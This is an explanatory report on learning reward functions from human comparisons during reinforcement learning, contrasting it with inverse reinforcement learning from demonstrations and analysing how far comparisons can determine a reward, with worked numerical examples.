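# Learning a reward function from preferences during reinforcement learning

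## What does it mean to infer a reward from comparisons during training?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that controls a robot or plays a video game, by trial and error. A reward function gives each of the agent's actions a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Usually an engineer writes the reward function before training begins. When nobody knows how to write it, a person can instead watch two short recordings of the agent and pick the better one, repeating this a few hundred or a few thousand times. A second algorithm then searches for a reward function that would explain those choices. In the online version, this happens while the agent is training, so the reward function keeps changing as the agent learns from it.

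### A robot learning to walk

Suppose a simulated two-legged robot has to learn to walk. Its *state* is the position of its body and the angles and speeds of its joints. Its *action* is the set of torques its motors apply for the next fraction of a second. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and is now usually a neural network. Running the policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions the robot passes through. The *reward function* gives a number to each state and action. Distance covered is the obvious choice for walking, and *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) uses it as an example of a reward that the environment supplies more or less by itself.

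The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of rewards along the whole trajectory. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

$$r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot, standing upright, can either lunge or take a small step. The lunge earns a reward of 1.0 but makes the robot fall, after which it earns nothing more. The small step earns only 0.4 but leaves the robot upright, so it can keep taking small steps. Lunging therefore has a return of 1.0, while walking has a return of 0.4 + 0.36 + 0.324 + …, which comes to 4.0. These returns are values of the *Q-function*, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. (The network that estimates it is the *critic*.) The lunge has the higher reward but the lower Q-value,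 because the reward function rates only the current step and the Q-function also takes into account everything the policy will do next.

Most tasks are harder to put into numbers than walking. Fürnkranz and colleagues point to earlier work on medical treatment that set the reward for a patient's death at −60, a number that is hard to justify over −50 or −600. In football, a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but nobody can say by how much. People still rank such things all the time. Chess annotators mark moves on a six-level scale from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, without having to decide how many points to deduct for a blunder.

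Badly guessed reward values can do real damage, because the agent optimises whatever reward it gets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

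### From choices back to rewards

Preference learning is an inverse problem because it infers the reward that would explain a person's choices, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is closely related but starts from demonstrations. Psychologists have proposed that people work out what others like in a similar way, by inverting a model of how those others make decisions. *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning* tests this proposal, and its data support it.

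To invert a model one first needs the forward version, a rule that goes from rewards to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The person sees two *segments*, short pieces of trajectory; Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of the estimated rewards over all the steps in segment σ. The model then gives the probability that the person prefers the first segment as

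$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Chess ratings work the same way, as Christiano and colleagues note, because the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Some versions add a parameter for how reliably the person picks the segment with the higher total. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) divide the difference by a temperature β in *Reward Learning with Trees*. If the sums differ by 1.0, the model predicts that the person picks the segment with the higher total 88% of the time when β is 0.5 and 62% of the time when β is 2.

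The learner fits the reward function by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the person actually chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( y_1 \log p_1 + y_2 \log p_2 \right)$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons so far. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's probabilities that the person prefers the first segment and the second. The labels $y_1$ and $y_2$ are 1 for the chosen segment and 0 for the other. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a person can also call a tie, which makes both labels ½, or judge the two incomparable, which keeps the pair out of the database. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) still starts from the Bradley-Terry model and the cross-entropy loss, but it discounts rewards within a segment. Christiano and colleagues did not discount, which in effect assumes that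 the person does not care whether the good part of a segment comes early or late.

For example, a person compares two clips of a robot. In the first, the robot strides quickly, bent double. In the second, it walks more slowly with its torso upright. The current reward estimate gives the first clip a total of 2.0 and the second a total of 1.0, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the person picks the first. The person picks the second, so the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. If they had picked the first, the loss would have been 0.31.

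The gradient of the loss with respect to each clip's total is the predicted probability of that clip minus its label, so here it is +0.73 for the first clip and −0.73 for the second. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so if the two totals could change independently, a step of size 0.1 would take them to about 1.93 and 1.07. The gap would narrow from 1.0 to 0.85, and the prediction would drop from 73% to 70%. If the person had picked the first clip, the gap would have grown by only 0.05, because the step is smaller when the predicted probability of the chosen clip is higher.

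The totals all come from one reward function with shared parameters, so lowering the reward for a bent-over stride in this clip also lowers it for similar strides everywhere else. That is how a few hundred comparisons can shape behaviour over millions of steps. But a single comparison doesn't show whether the problem was the bent torso or, say, the swing of the left knee, because the total is a plain sum and every step in the losing clip gets the same downward push. The learner can only tell these features apart using other comparisons in which one appears without the other.

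Bewley and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores and make them more consistently, partly because they do not have to keep an absolute scale from drifting. Christiano and colleagues found the same with their own raters. To remove human inconsistency, they also had a program supply the exact total reward of each segment, and the learner fitted its reward function to those totals instead of to comparisons. On the simulated robots, comparisons still worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely that the totals were hard to fit. On Atari games, where the experimenters had clipped the rewards so that little more than the sign mattered, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

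### Online and offline

*Online preference learning* collects comparisons of the agent's current behaviour and updates the reward while the policy trains. *Offline preference learning* uses a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand.

The walking robot shows why the timing of the comparisons matters. At first it flails on the floor, so the person compares different ways of flailing and prefers those in which the torso comes off the ground. The fitted reward then captures something about torso height but nothing about gait. The agent learns to stand up by training on this reward, and it then reaches states that no comparison has covered, where the reward function's output is unreliable. Further comparisons, now between clips of a standing robot, let the person favour the clip in which it shifts a foot forward. Without them, the agent keeps optimising an unreliable reward.

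Bewley and colleagues describe one of the simplest loops that keep the comparisons current. After every training episode, a person compares the newest trajectory with a few random old ones, the algorithm refits the reward to all the comparisons so far, and the agent trains on the updated reward in the next episode.

Christiano and colleagues also tested gathering all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout it. The learned reward function captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to strange behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Human error cannot explain this, because the labels came from a program with access to the game's score. However, the Atari curves average only three runs, and the Pong failure happened only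 sometimes.

This result does not necessarily extend to offline learning in general, because the Pong agents had a frozen reward but could still visit any states it led them to. Offline methods typically freeze the behaviour data too. In *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023), the learner has a fixed log of past behaviour and a fixed set of comparisons, and the training algorithm keeps the policy close to what the log contains. This limits how far the policy can move into states that nobody has judged. Offline learning is practical because nobody has to be available during training, but if the policy does find a flaw in the reward, no new comparison will correct it.

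The two are less distinct than their names suggest. Christiano and colleagues requested labels less often as training went on, cutting the rate by about half each time the length of training doubled. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) describes methods with a learned reward as making most of their queries early in training, and contrasts them with its own online algorithm, which makes queries throughout. An online method that makes nearly all its queries in the first tenth of training can have some of the same problems as the Pong agents.

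### Where the idea came from

The online loop predates its use with deep networks. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a robot demonstrate a policy, asked an expert to rank it against earlier ones, fitted an estimate of the policy's return to the rankings, and used the estimate to propose the next policy. They designed the method for swarm robotics, where simulators were poor and no expert could demonstrate the right behaviour for a single robot. They grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, described each policy by the fraction of time it spent in each cluster, and scored it with a weighted sum of those fractions. They pointed out that a cluster's weight could rise or fall during training. For example, a situation that looked valuable early could lose its value once the expert had seen better policies.

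Two other approaches appeared the next year. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) shortened the demonstrations to snippets, ten steps long in most of their tasks, and started both snippets in a pair from the same state. Their learner inferred the expert's target policy rather than a separate reward function. They assumed that the expert tended to prefer whichever snippet looked more like what that policy would have done. A program played the expert in their experiments. Fürnkranz and colleagues moved further from numerical rewards. They let preferences form a partial order, in which some trajectories are not comparable, and trained the agent to rank its actions in each state.

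Christiano and colleagues combined short clips with a fitted reward, represented the reward by a deep network, and dropped the requirement that both clips start from the same state. Compared with Akrour's later work, which asked people to judge whole trajectories, they collected about a hundred times as many judgements using less than ten times as much human time. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward for this behaviour by hand.

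### The name

In the literature, *Inverse Preference Learning* (IPL) is a particular algorithm by Hejna and Sadigh, though a reader could reasonably use the name for everything described so far. IPL has no separate reward network and instead derives the reward from a Q-function. Hejna and Sadigh describe it as "specifically designed for learning from offline preference data", and *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024) lists it among its offline baselines and PEBBLE, a 2021 method, among its online ones. Hejna and Sadigh also say that IPL can run with online reinforcement learning algorithms, and they report a combination with PEBBLE in an appendix. No published method appears to be called "online inverse preference learning".

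The word "preferences" can also refer to a reward inferred from behaviour, without any comparisons. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, use it for the hidden reward of an agent that they watch. The wording in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) is even closer to ours, but there a predictor watches a learner act online and tries to infer the reward that the learner is gradually getting better at pursuing. In this report, "online preference learning" means fitting a reward to comparisons of the agent's current behaviour while it trains, and "IPL" means only Hejna and Sadigh's algorithm.

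## How does this differ from inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also infers a reward function from human behavior, but it uses demonstrations rather than choices between clips. For example, someone drives a car, and an algorithm searches for a reward function under which that driving is optimal. IRL treats a demonstration as better than everything else the person could have done, whereas a comparison only ranks one clip above another. Most practical differences between the approaches follow from this difference.

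### Rewards under which a demonstration is optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave IRL its standard form. Suppose there are finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, and the demonstrator takes action $a_1$ everywhere. Relabelling the actions in each state makes this last assumption true of any deterministic policy. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and let $R$ be the vector of state rewards. The demonstrator's expected returns $V$ satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$.

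The demonstrator's policy is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average, which means that $P_{a_1}V \geq P_aV$ in every state. The reward of the current state drops out, as the derivation by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, makes clear, because the agent gets it whichever action it takes. Substituting for V turns this into a requirement on R:

$$P_{a_1}(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\geq\; P_a(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

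These constraints are linear in R, and R = 0 satisfies all of them, because if every state has zero reward, every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 to fix their scale, which also excludes the all-zero reward. But a reward that is the same in every state still satisfies the constraints, and it too makes every policy optimal.

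The set of rewards that fit the demonstrations is also very large. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows how to generate this set in tasks of fixed length. For any choice of a value for each state and a non-negative penalty for each action the demonstrator avoids, some reward function produces exactly those numbers and makes the demonstrator optimal. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that even exact knowledge of the demonstrator's policy does not single out one reward, so collecting more demonstrations doesn't solve the problem.

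Ng and Russell therefore added two rules for picking a reward from the set, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. One prefers rewards that make the demonstrator's action much better than the next best one, with a cap on the size of the rewards so that the gap can't grow forever. The other penalises the sum of the absolute rewards, so that most states end up with a reward of zero. A linear programme can optimise both at once. However, the rules encode a guess about what reward functions usually look like, and the demonstrations provide no evidence for it.

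### Copying the performance without the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way around the ambiguity. They wanted an agent that performs as well as the demonstrator, and for that it doesn't need the demonstrator's actual reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). In driving, the features might be whether the car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. They then defined a policy's *feature expectations* as the discounted total of each feature that it collects on average:

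$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

A policy's expected return is w · μ(π), where w is the vector of reward weights and μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations. A policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore has the same expected return as the demonstrator, whatever the weights are.

Their algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls below a tolerance ε. At that point, for any weights of bounded size, some policy on the list does at least as well as the demonstrator minus ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that with k features this takes at most on the order of

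$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$$

rounds. Each round contains a complete reinforcement learning problem. The weights from the last round need not resemble the demonstrator's, as Abbeel and Ng say themselves, because their only job was to separate the demonstrator from the earlier policies. The method also doesn't need an optimal demonstrator, but its guarantee is relative to whoever gave the demonstrations, so copying a mediocre driver gives a mediocre driver.

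### Demonstrators who make mistakes

People are inconsistent, and a few odd choices can leave the all-zero reward as the only one that makes everything they did optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the hard constraints with probabilities. If actions have predictable outcomes, their model gives a path ζ with feature counts $f_\zeta$ the probability

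$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}}$$

where θ holds the reward weights and the sum runs over every possible path. Many distributions over paths reproduce the demonstrator's average feature counts. This one has the highest entropy among them, meaning that it adds no preferences beyond those the counts require. The learner picks the θ that makes the demonstrated paths most likely. The gradient is the demonstrator's feature counts minus the counts that the model expects, so if taxi drivers use the motorway more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up.

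The Bradley-Terry model is this same formula with only two paths in the sum, because preference learning treats a comparison as a choice between two paths. This makes Z trivial to compute. Maximum-entropy IRL treats a demonstration as a choice from all possible paths, so Z is much harder to compute, as the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues handle this with a backward pass, which calculates how much each state contributes to Z, and a forward pass, which calculates the expected number of visits to each state under the model. Running both passes is close to solving the reinforcement learning problem itself, and the learner has to repeat them whenever θ changes.

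Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network with more than 300,000 segments. They trained on 20% of the usable trips and predicted the route of each remaining trip from its start and destination. On average, 78.8% of the distance matched the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. A model that assigns probabilities to individual actions instead of whole paths reached 77.3%, a small difference from 78.8% that they report as statistically significant.

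The action-level model comes from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007). They assume that a demonstrator in state s picks action a with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}$, where Q* is the Q-function of the best policy for reward R and α measures confidence in the demonstrator. Combining this with a prior gives a probability distribution over reward functions. In one of their examples, a demonstrator keeps returning to a group of three states, any of which could hold the reward. The distribution includes all three possibilities, whereas a method that outputs a single answer has to pick one. They also proved that an agent acting under this uncertainty minimises its expected loss by optimising the average reward function.

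Whether a model assigns probabilities to whole paths or to individual actions affects what the learner infers. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same road. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model splits the probability equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. A learner using the action model would therefore infer that a driver who used all three routes equally often disliked the separate one.

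### The same problem with both kinds of evidence

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a garden to a gate by one of four routes of equal length. A route's reward is the number of puddle squares it crosses times a weight p, plus the number of flowerbed squares it crosses times a weight f. Paving squares add nothing.

| Route | Puddle squares | Flowerbed squares | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
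| Short puddle | 2 | 0 | 2p |
| Flowerbed | 0 | 2 | 2f |
| Long puddle | 3 | 0 | 3p |

A person steers the robot along the paved route. If this route is optimal, then 0 ≥ 2p, 0 ≥ 2f and 0 ≥ 3p, so neither weight is positive. This one demonstration is enough to identify the best route, but not to determine whether flowerbeds are worse than puddles. If a wheelbarrow blocks the paving, the robot can't determine which of the other routes is best.

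Maximum-entropy IRL would produce an answer, but it wouldn't be trustworthy. With both weights at zero, every route has a probability of ¼, so the expected counts are 1.25 puddle squares and 0.5 flowerbed squares. The demonstrator crossed neither, so the gradient is −1.25 for p and −0.5 for f. The first update penalizes puddles two and a half times as much as flowerbeds, only because more of the alternative routes contain puddles.

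Now suppose that the person never steers the robot and only watches it take poor routes. They prefer the short puddle route to the flowerbed route, which suggests that p > f. This doesn't show whether either is bad. They then prefer the short puddle route to the long one, which suggests that p < 0. Together, these answers give f < p < 0, so the paved route is best, although nobody has shown it to the robot or judged it. The answers also determine what the robot should do about the wheelbarrow. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each answer is only probably right, so in practice the learner would benefit from several answers to each comparison.

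A clumsy demonstration would have misled IRL here. If the person means to use the paving but ends up on the short puddle route, a learner that assumes the demonstration is optimal needs 2p ≥ 0 and 2p ≥ 3p, so it concludes that p = 0 and puddles don't matter. Maximum-entropy IRL allows for mistakes, but its first update raises p by 0.75 times the step size, as if the person liked puddles. The same person could still have answered both comparisons correctly.

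### Point by point

| | IRL from demonstrations | Online preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Recordings of someone doing the task | Choices between pairs of segments |
| Assumption about the person | Acts optimally or nearly so | Tends to choose the segment with the higher total reward |
| Planning inside reward inference | Usually, and repeatedly | None |
| Skill the person needs | Doing the task well | Recognising which of two attempts is better |
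| Source of the behaviour | The demonstrator | The agent in training |

Assuming that the person acts optimally involves other assumptions. Ramachandran and Amir state that their demonstrator isn't exploring and follows a policy that doesn't change over time. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues object to classical IRL's assumption that the person acts alone. Someone who knows that a robot is watching may do better to teach, for instance by showing things that they would skip if they only wanted the job done. They prove that behaving optimally in isolation is a suboptimal way to communicate one's reward. Preference learning instead assumes that people compare clips by total reward, which may also be false.

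Learning from demonstrations requires planning because, to check that a demonstration is the best option available, the learner has to know the alternatives and how good they would have been under each candidate reward. In Bayesian IRL this can mean solving a planning problem thousands of times, according to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ramachandran and Amir reduce the computation by starting from the previous candidate reward's optimal policy, since the optimal policy usually changes only a little between candidates. With comparisons, the alternative is the other clip, so fitting the reward is ordinary classification, and reinforcement learning is needed only to train the policy.

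This difference holds for typical methods but not for all. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, say repeated planning and delicate inner optimisation are common in practice, but show that a linear equation characterises the solution for one standard version of the problem. Some imitation learning methods avoid the inner loop by working directly on a Q-function, and IPL's central technique comes from them.

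A learner can only correct mistakes that appear in its data, so it matters who produces the behaviour. A good driver's recordings contain few skids, so a learner can infer little from them about how bad one kind of skid is compared with another. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does generate bad policies of its own, but no person evaluates them. In effect, it treats the demonstrator as better than the agent in every comparison, and it has no way to rank two of its own attempts. In online preference learning, a person ranks the agent's attempts against each other. The drawback is that the agent has to produce behaviour worth comparing.

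### Ranked demonstrations and other mixtures

Some methods learn from demonstrations without assuming that they are good. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) started with a fixed set of demonstrations, ranked from worst to best. Their algorithm, T-REX, cuts snippets out of the demonstrations, fits a reward network to the rankings with the same cross-entropy loss that preference learning uses, and trains an agent on the result. If the reward captures what improves from the worst demonstration to the best, the agent can learn to do better than the best one. On Atari games and simulated robots, it often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The garden robot found the paving in the same way, from a ranking that put one bad route above others. But T-REX relies on its learned reward in a region that no demonstration reached.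 In the terms used here, T-REX is offline preference learning, despite the word "inverse" in the paper's full title.

Weak demonstrators can also help alongside a good one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that they can significantly shrink the set of rewards that fit. In the garden, suppose the first person takes the paved route and a second takes the short puddle route, which we know loses them at most 1 unit of reward. Then 2p ≥ −1, so p lies between −0.5 and 0. The paved demonstration alone put no lower limit on p. This only works if we know roughly how bad the second person is.

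Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treat IRL as a problem of preference elicitation and also infer the demonstrator's skill. Economists were already inferring what people want from what they do, under the name of revealed preferences. But AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that work on eliciting preferences usually concerns one-step decisions, whereas IRL deals with long sequences. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put a joint prior on the reward function and the policy, which generalises Ramachandran and Amir's method. In their experiments, they recovered preferences accurately even from agents that served those preferences badly, and the resulting policies did better than the demonstrations. IRL can therefore sometimes outperform the demonstrator, provided that the model of the demonstrator's mistakes is about right.

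In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) put demonstrations and comparisons into one framework. A person picks an option c from a set C, and each option corresponds to a trajectory ξ(c), or more generally to a distribution over trajectories. The probability of the choice is

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\xi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\xi(c'))}}$$

where r(ξ) is the total reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. For a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the person could have produced. For a comparison it contains two. The framework also covers less obvious feedback, such as pushing a robot's arm aside, where the alternative was to leave it alone. A learner can multiply the probabilities from all these sources and fit one reward to everything. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value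 Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two sources for a more specific purpose, to infer what moral values mean in a given setting and how much weight different agents give them.

The weak point is the set C, the options the person chose from. C is known for a comparison, because the learner chose the two clips, but somebody has to guess it for a demonstration. If the person in the garden didn't know about the flowerbed route, we can't learn anything about flowerbeds from their not taking it, but the formula would still count it as evidence against crossing flowerbeds.

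### Watching someone who is still learning

Abdel Sadek and colleagues drop the assumption that the demonstrator's policy is fixed. In their example, the user of a film recommender is still learning which films they like and so tries genres they will later abandon. The predictor (here, the recommender) observes the states and actions of the learner (the user) but not the rewards, and how much it can infer about the rewards depends on how the learner makes mistakes.

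One of their models is a *no-regret* learner, whose total shortfall compared with the best policy grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so its average shortfall per step goes to zero. The predictor can work out good behaviour from this learner simply by assuming that the best action in each state is whatever the learner did the last time it was there. If the learner's total shortfall is at most f(T), then the total shortfall from acting on these guesses is at most f(T) plus the number of states.

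However, the predictor can't always find out how much better one action is than another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any prediction method, there is some no-regret learner for which the error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to T. In an extreme case, a learner that picks the best action from the first step onward has no regret, and it behaves the same way whether the second-best action is nearly as good or terrible.

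Their other model is a learner whose behaviour approaches a Boltzmann policy, which takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. This learner never stops making mistakes, but it makes small ones more often than large ones, so the predictor can infer the values from how often the learner takes each action. If β is 1 and the learner settles on taking one of two actions 73% of the time, the gap between their values is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. Early choices distort this estimate, but their effect fades as long as the learner's own estimates converge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove guarantees for this strategy, which requires knowing β and fixing the sum of the values. They conjecture, but do not prove, a similar guarantee for the distance between the predicted policy and the learner's eventual policy.

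A demonstrator who makes the right kind of mistakes can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. But this requires real people to make mistakes at the rates the model predicts, and someone who avoids an action out of habit would appear to dislike it. Asking people to compare two actions is a more direct way to learn the difference in reward between them. T-REX makes a weaker assumption about demonstrators who are still learning. Brown and colleagues also watched agents improve at a task and assumed only that later attempts were better than earlier ones.

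### When demonstrations are the better source

Demonstrations make sense when people do the task well and would be doing it anyway. The Pittsburgh taxi drivers produced over 3,000 hours of data without labelling anything, and getting as much information from comparisons would have meant hiring people to watch clips of taxis. A good demonstration also carries more information than an answer to a comparison, which gives at most one bit. If any of 1,024 routes could be the best, a single perfect demonstration identifies it, while a learner using comparisons needs at least ten answers, even if it picks every pair ideally.

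Demonstrations are also better when an untrained agent is unlikely to do anything useful by chance. A robot moving at random will probably never open a door, so the person comparing clips of its behavior won't see a door open, and their choices will provide little information about how to open one. On real hardware, random movement can also be expensive. The Gradient notes that a helicopter exploring at random would almost certainly crash on its first trial, and a pilot's recordings give it a safer starting point.

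Demonstrations lose their advantage when people can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it. For example, almost nobody could supply the joint torques that make a simulated figure run, though anyone can see whether it is running properly. This is why Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip. For tasks in between, such as driving in unusual conditions, it seems sensible to start from demonstrations and then compare the agent's own attempts, which will contain mistakes that are missing from a good driver's demonstrations.

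## How much of the reward can comparisons determine, and how many are needed?

Even unlimited demonstrations don't single out one reward function. Comparisons rule out more of the candidates, but usually not all of them. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, call a reward function *compatible* if it reproduces the person's choice probabilities for every pair of trajectories. If $u_r(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory τ under the reward function r, the set of compatible rewards is

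$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r : P(\tau \succ \tau') = g\big(u_r(\tau) - u_r(\tau')\big) \text{ for every pair } \tau, \tau' \,\}$$

The function g turns a difference in total reward into a probability. If g is the logistic function, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If g is a step function, 0 for negative differences and 1 for positive ones, the person always picks the trajectory with the higher total.

A reward function can fit every comparison in a dataset without being compatible, because compatibility also covers the pairs that nobody has judged. Many reward functions therefore fit a small dataset, and several may fit even a dataset that covers every pair.

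### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose we add a constant c to the reward of every state and action. The total reward of every 50-step segment rises by 50c, so the difference between any two of these totals stays the same. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts the same choices, so no number of comparisons between segments of equal length can determine c.

The Q-function does change, because the agent collects the constant at every future step:

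$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c = 0.1 to every reward with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 raises every Q-value by 10. This doesn't change which action is best in any state, because all the actions gain the same amount. The constant is also harmless if every episode has the same length, since every policy then collects it equally often.

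The constant matters when the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. Suppose a walking robot earns 0.05 per step and its episode ends if it falls. With γ = 0.99, walking forever has a return of 5, while falling on the first step has a return of 0.05. If we subtract 0.1 from every reward, walking forever has a return of −5 and falling on the first step has a return of −0.05, so the best policy is to fall immediately. Adding a positive constant can instead make the agent avoid ending the episode. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a door, which ends the episode, and nothing otherwise. If we add 0.1 to every reward, wandering forever has a return of 10, while stepping through the door on the first step has a return of 1.1.

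Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, seem to have encountered the first of these problems. They fitted reward networks to comparisons and used the networks to train simulated robots from logged data. When the reward network could output negative numbers, the robots performed much worse in some of the locomotion tasks. They suspect that negative rewards pushed the agent towards dangerous actions that end the episode. They therefore added a final layer that replaces negative rewards with zero, but only in the two tasks where a fall ends the episode, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker.

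This fits the explanation but doesn't test it, because they give no scores for the runs without the extra layer. They list scores from earlier implementations of the ordinary reward network. On one hopper dataset their version scored 64.3 and the earlier one 11.6, but on one walker dataset theirs scored 90.8 and the earlier one 108.3. The implementations may differ in other ways, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the layer. The fix also makes sense only because the designers want the robot to stay upright. In the door task, forcing rewards to be non-negative wouldn't stop the robot from wandering.

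Comparing segments of different lengths would reveal the constant c, because a 60-step segment gains 10c more than a 50-step one. If the compared segments always have the same length, something else has to determine the constant, such as the final layer here or the regulariser in IPL.

### What each kind of comparison leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue which changes to a reward function are undetectable from each kind of data, even if the data are unlimited. Their rewards can depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. They show that comparisons of segments of every length fully determine the reward of every transition that can happen, provided that people follow the Bradley-Terry model and we know its temperature. (If we don't, doubling both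 the rewards and the temperature gives the same predictions.)

The result is this strong because it allows people to compare a single step with an empty segment, whose total reward is zero. The step's reward, including the additive constant, then follows directly from how often people pick the step. In practice, people can't watch an empty clip, and the clips they compare usually have equal lengths. Skalse and colleagues leave open exactly how a minimum or maximum length would affect the result.

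Comparisons of whole trajectories leave more ambiguity. *Potential shaping* assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If every starting state has the same potential, every trajectory's return changes by the same amount, so no choice between trajectories changes. Comparisons of whole trajectories therefore can't distinguish a reward given at the goal from one spread over the steps leading to it.

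Potential shaping lowers Q(s, a) by the potential Φ(s) for every action in a state, so it doesn't change which action is best. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case where Φ = −c/(1−γ) in every state. But potential shaping requires the potential to be zero in terminal states, where an episode ends, so the constant is harmless in endless tasks but can change which action is best for the robot that can fall.

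Noiseless choices are less informative than noisy ones, just as a perfect demonstrator can reveal less than one who makes mistakes. Suppose trajectory A has a total reward 0.1 higher than trajectory C, and trajectory B has a total reward 4 higher than C. Someone who never makes mistakes always picks A over C and B over C. Someone who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks A over C 52% of the time and B over C 98% of the time, so the frequencies show how large each difference is. Noiseless choices only provide a ranking, which leaves at least the scale of the rewards unknown. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noisy choices depends on the exact pattern of the noise.

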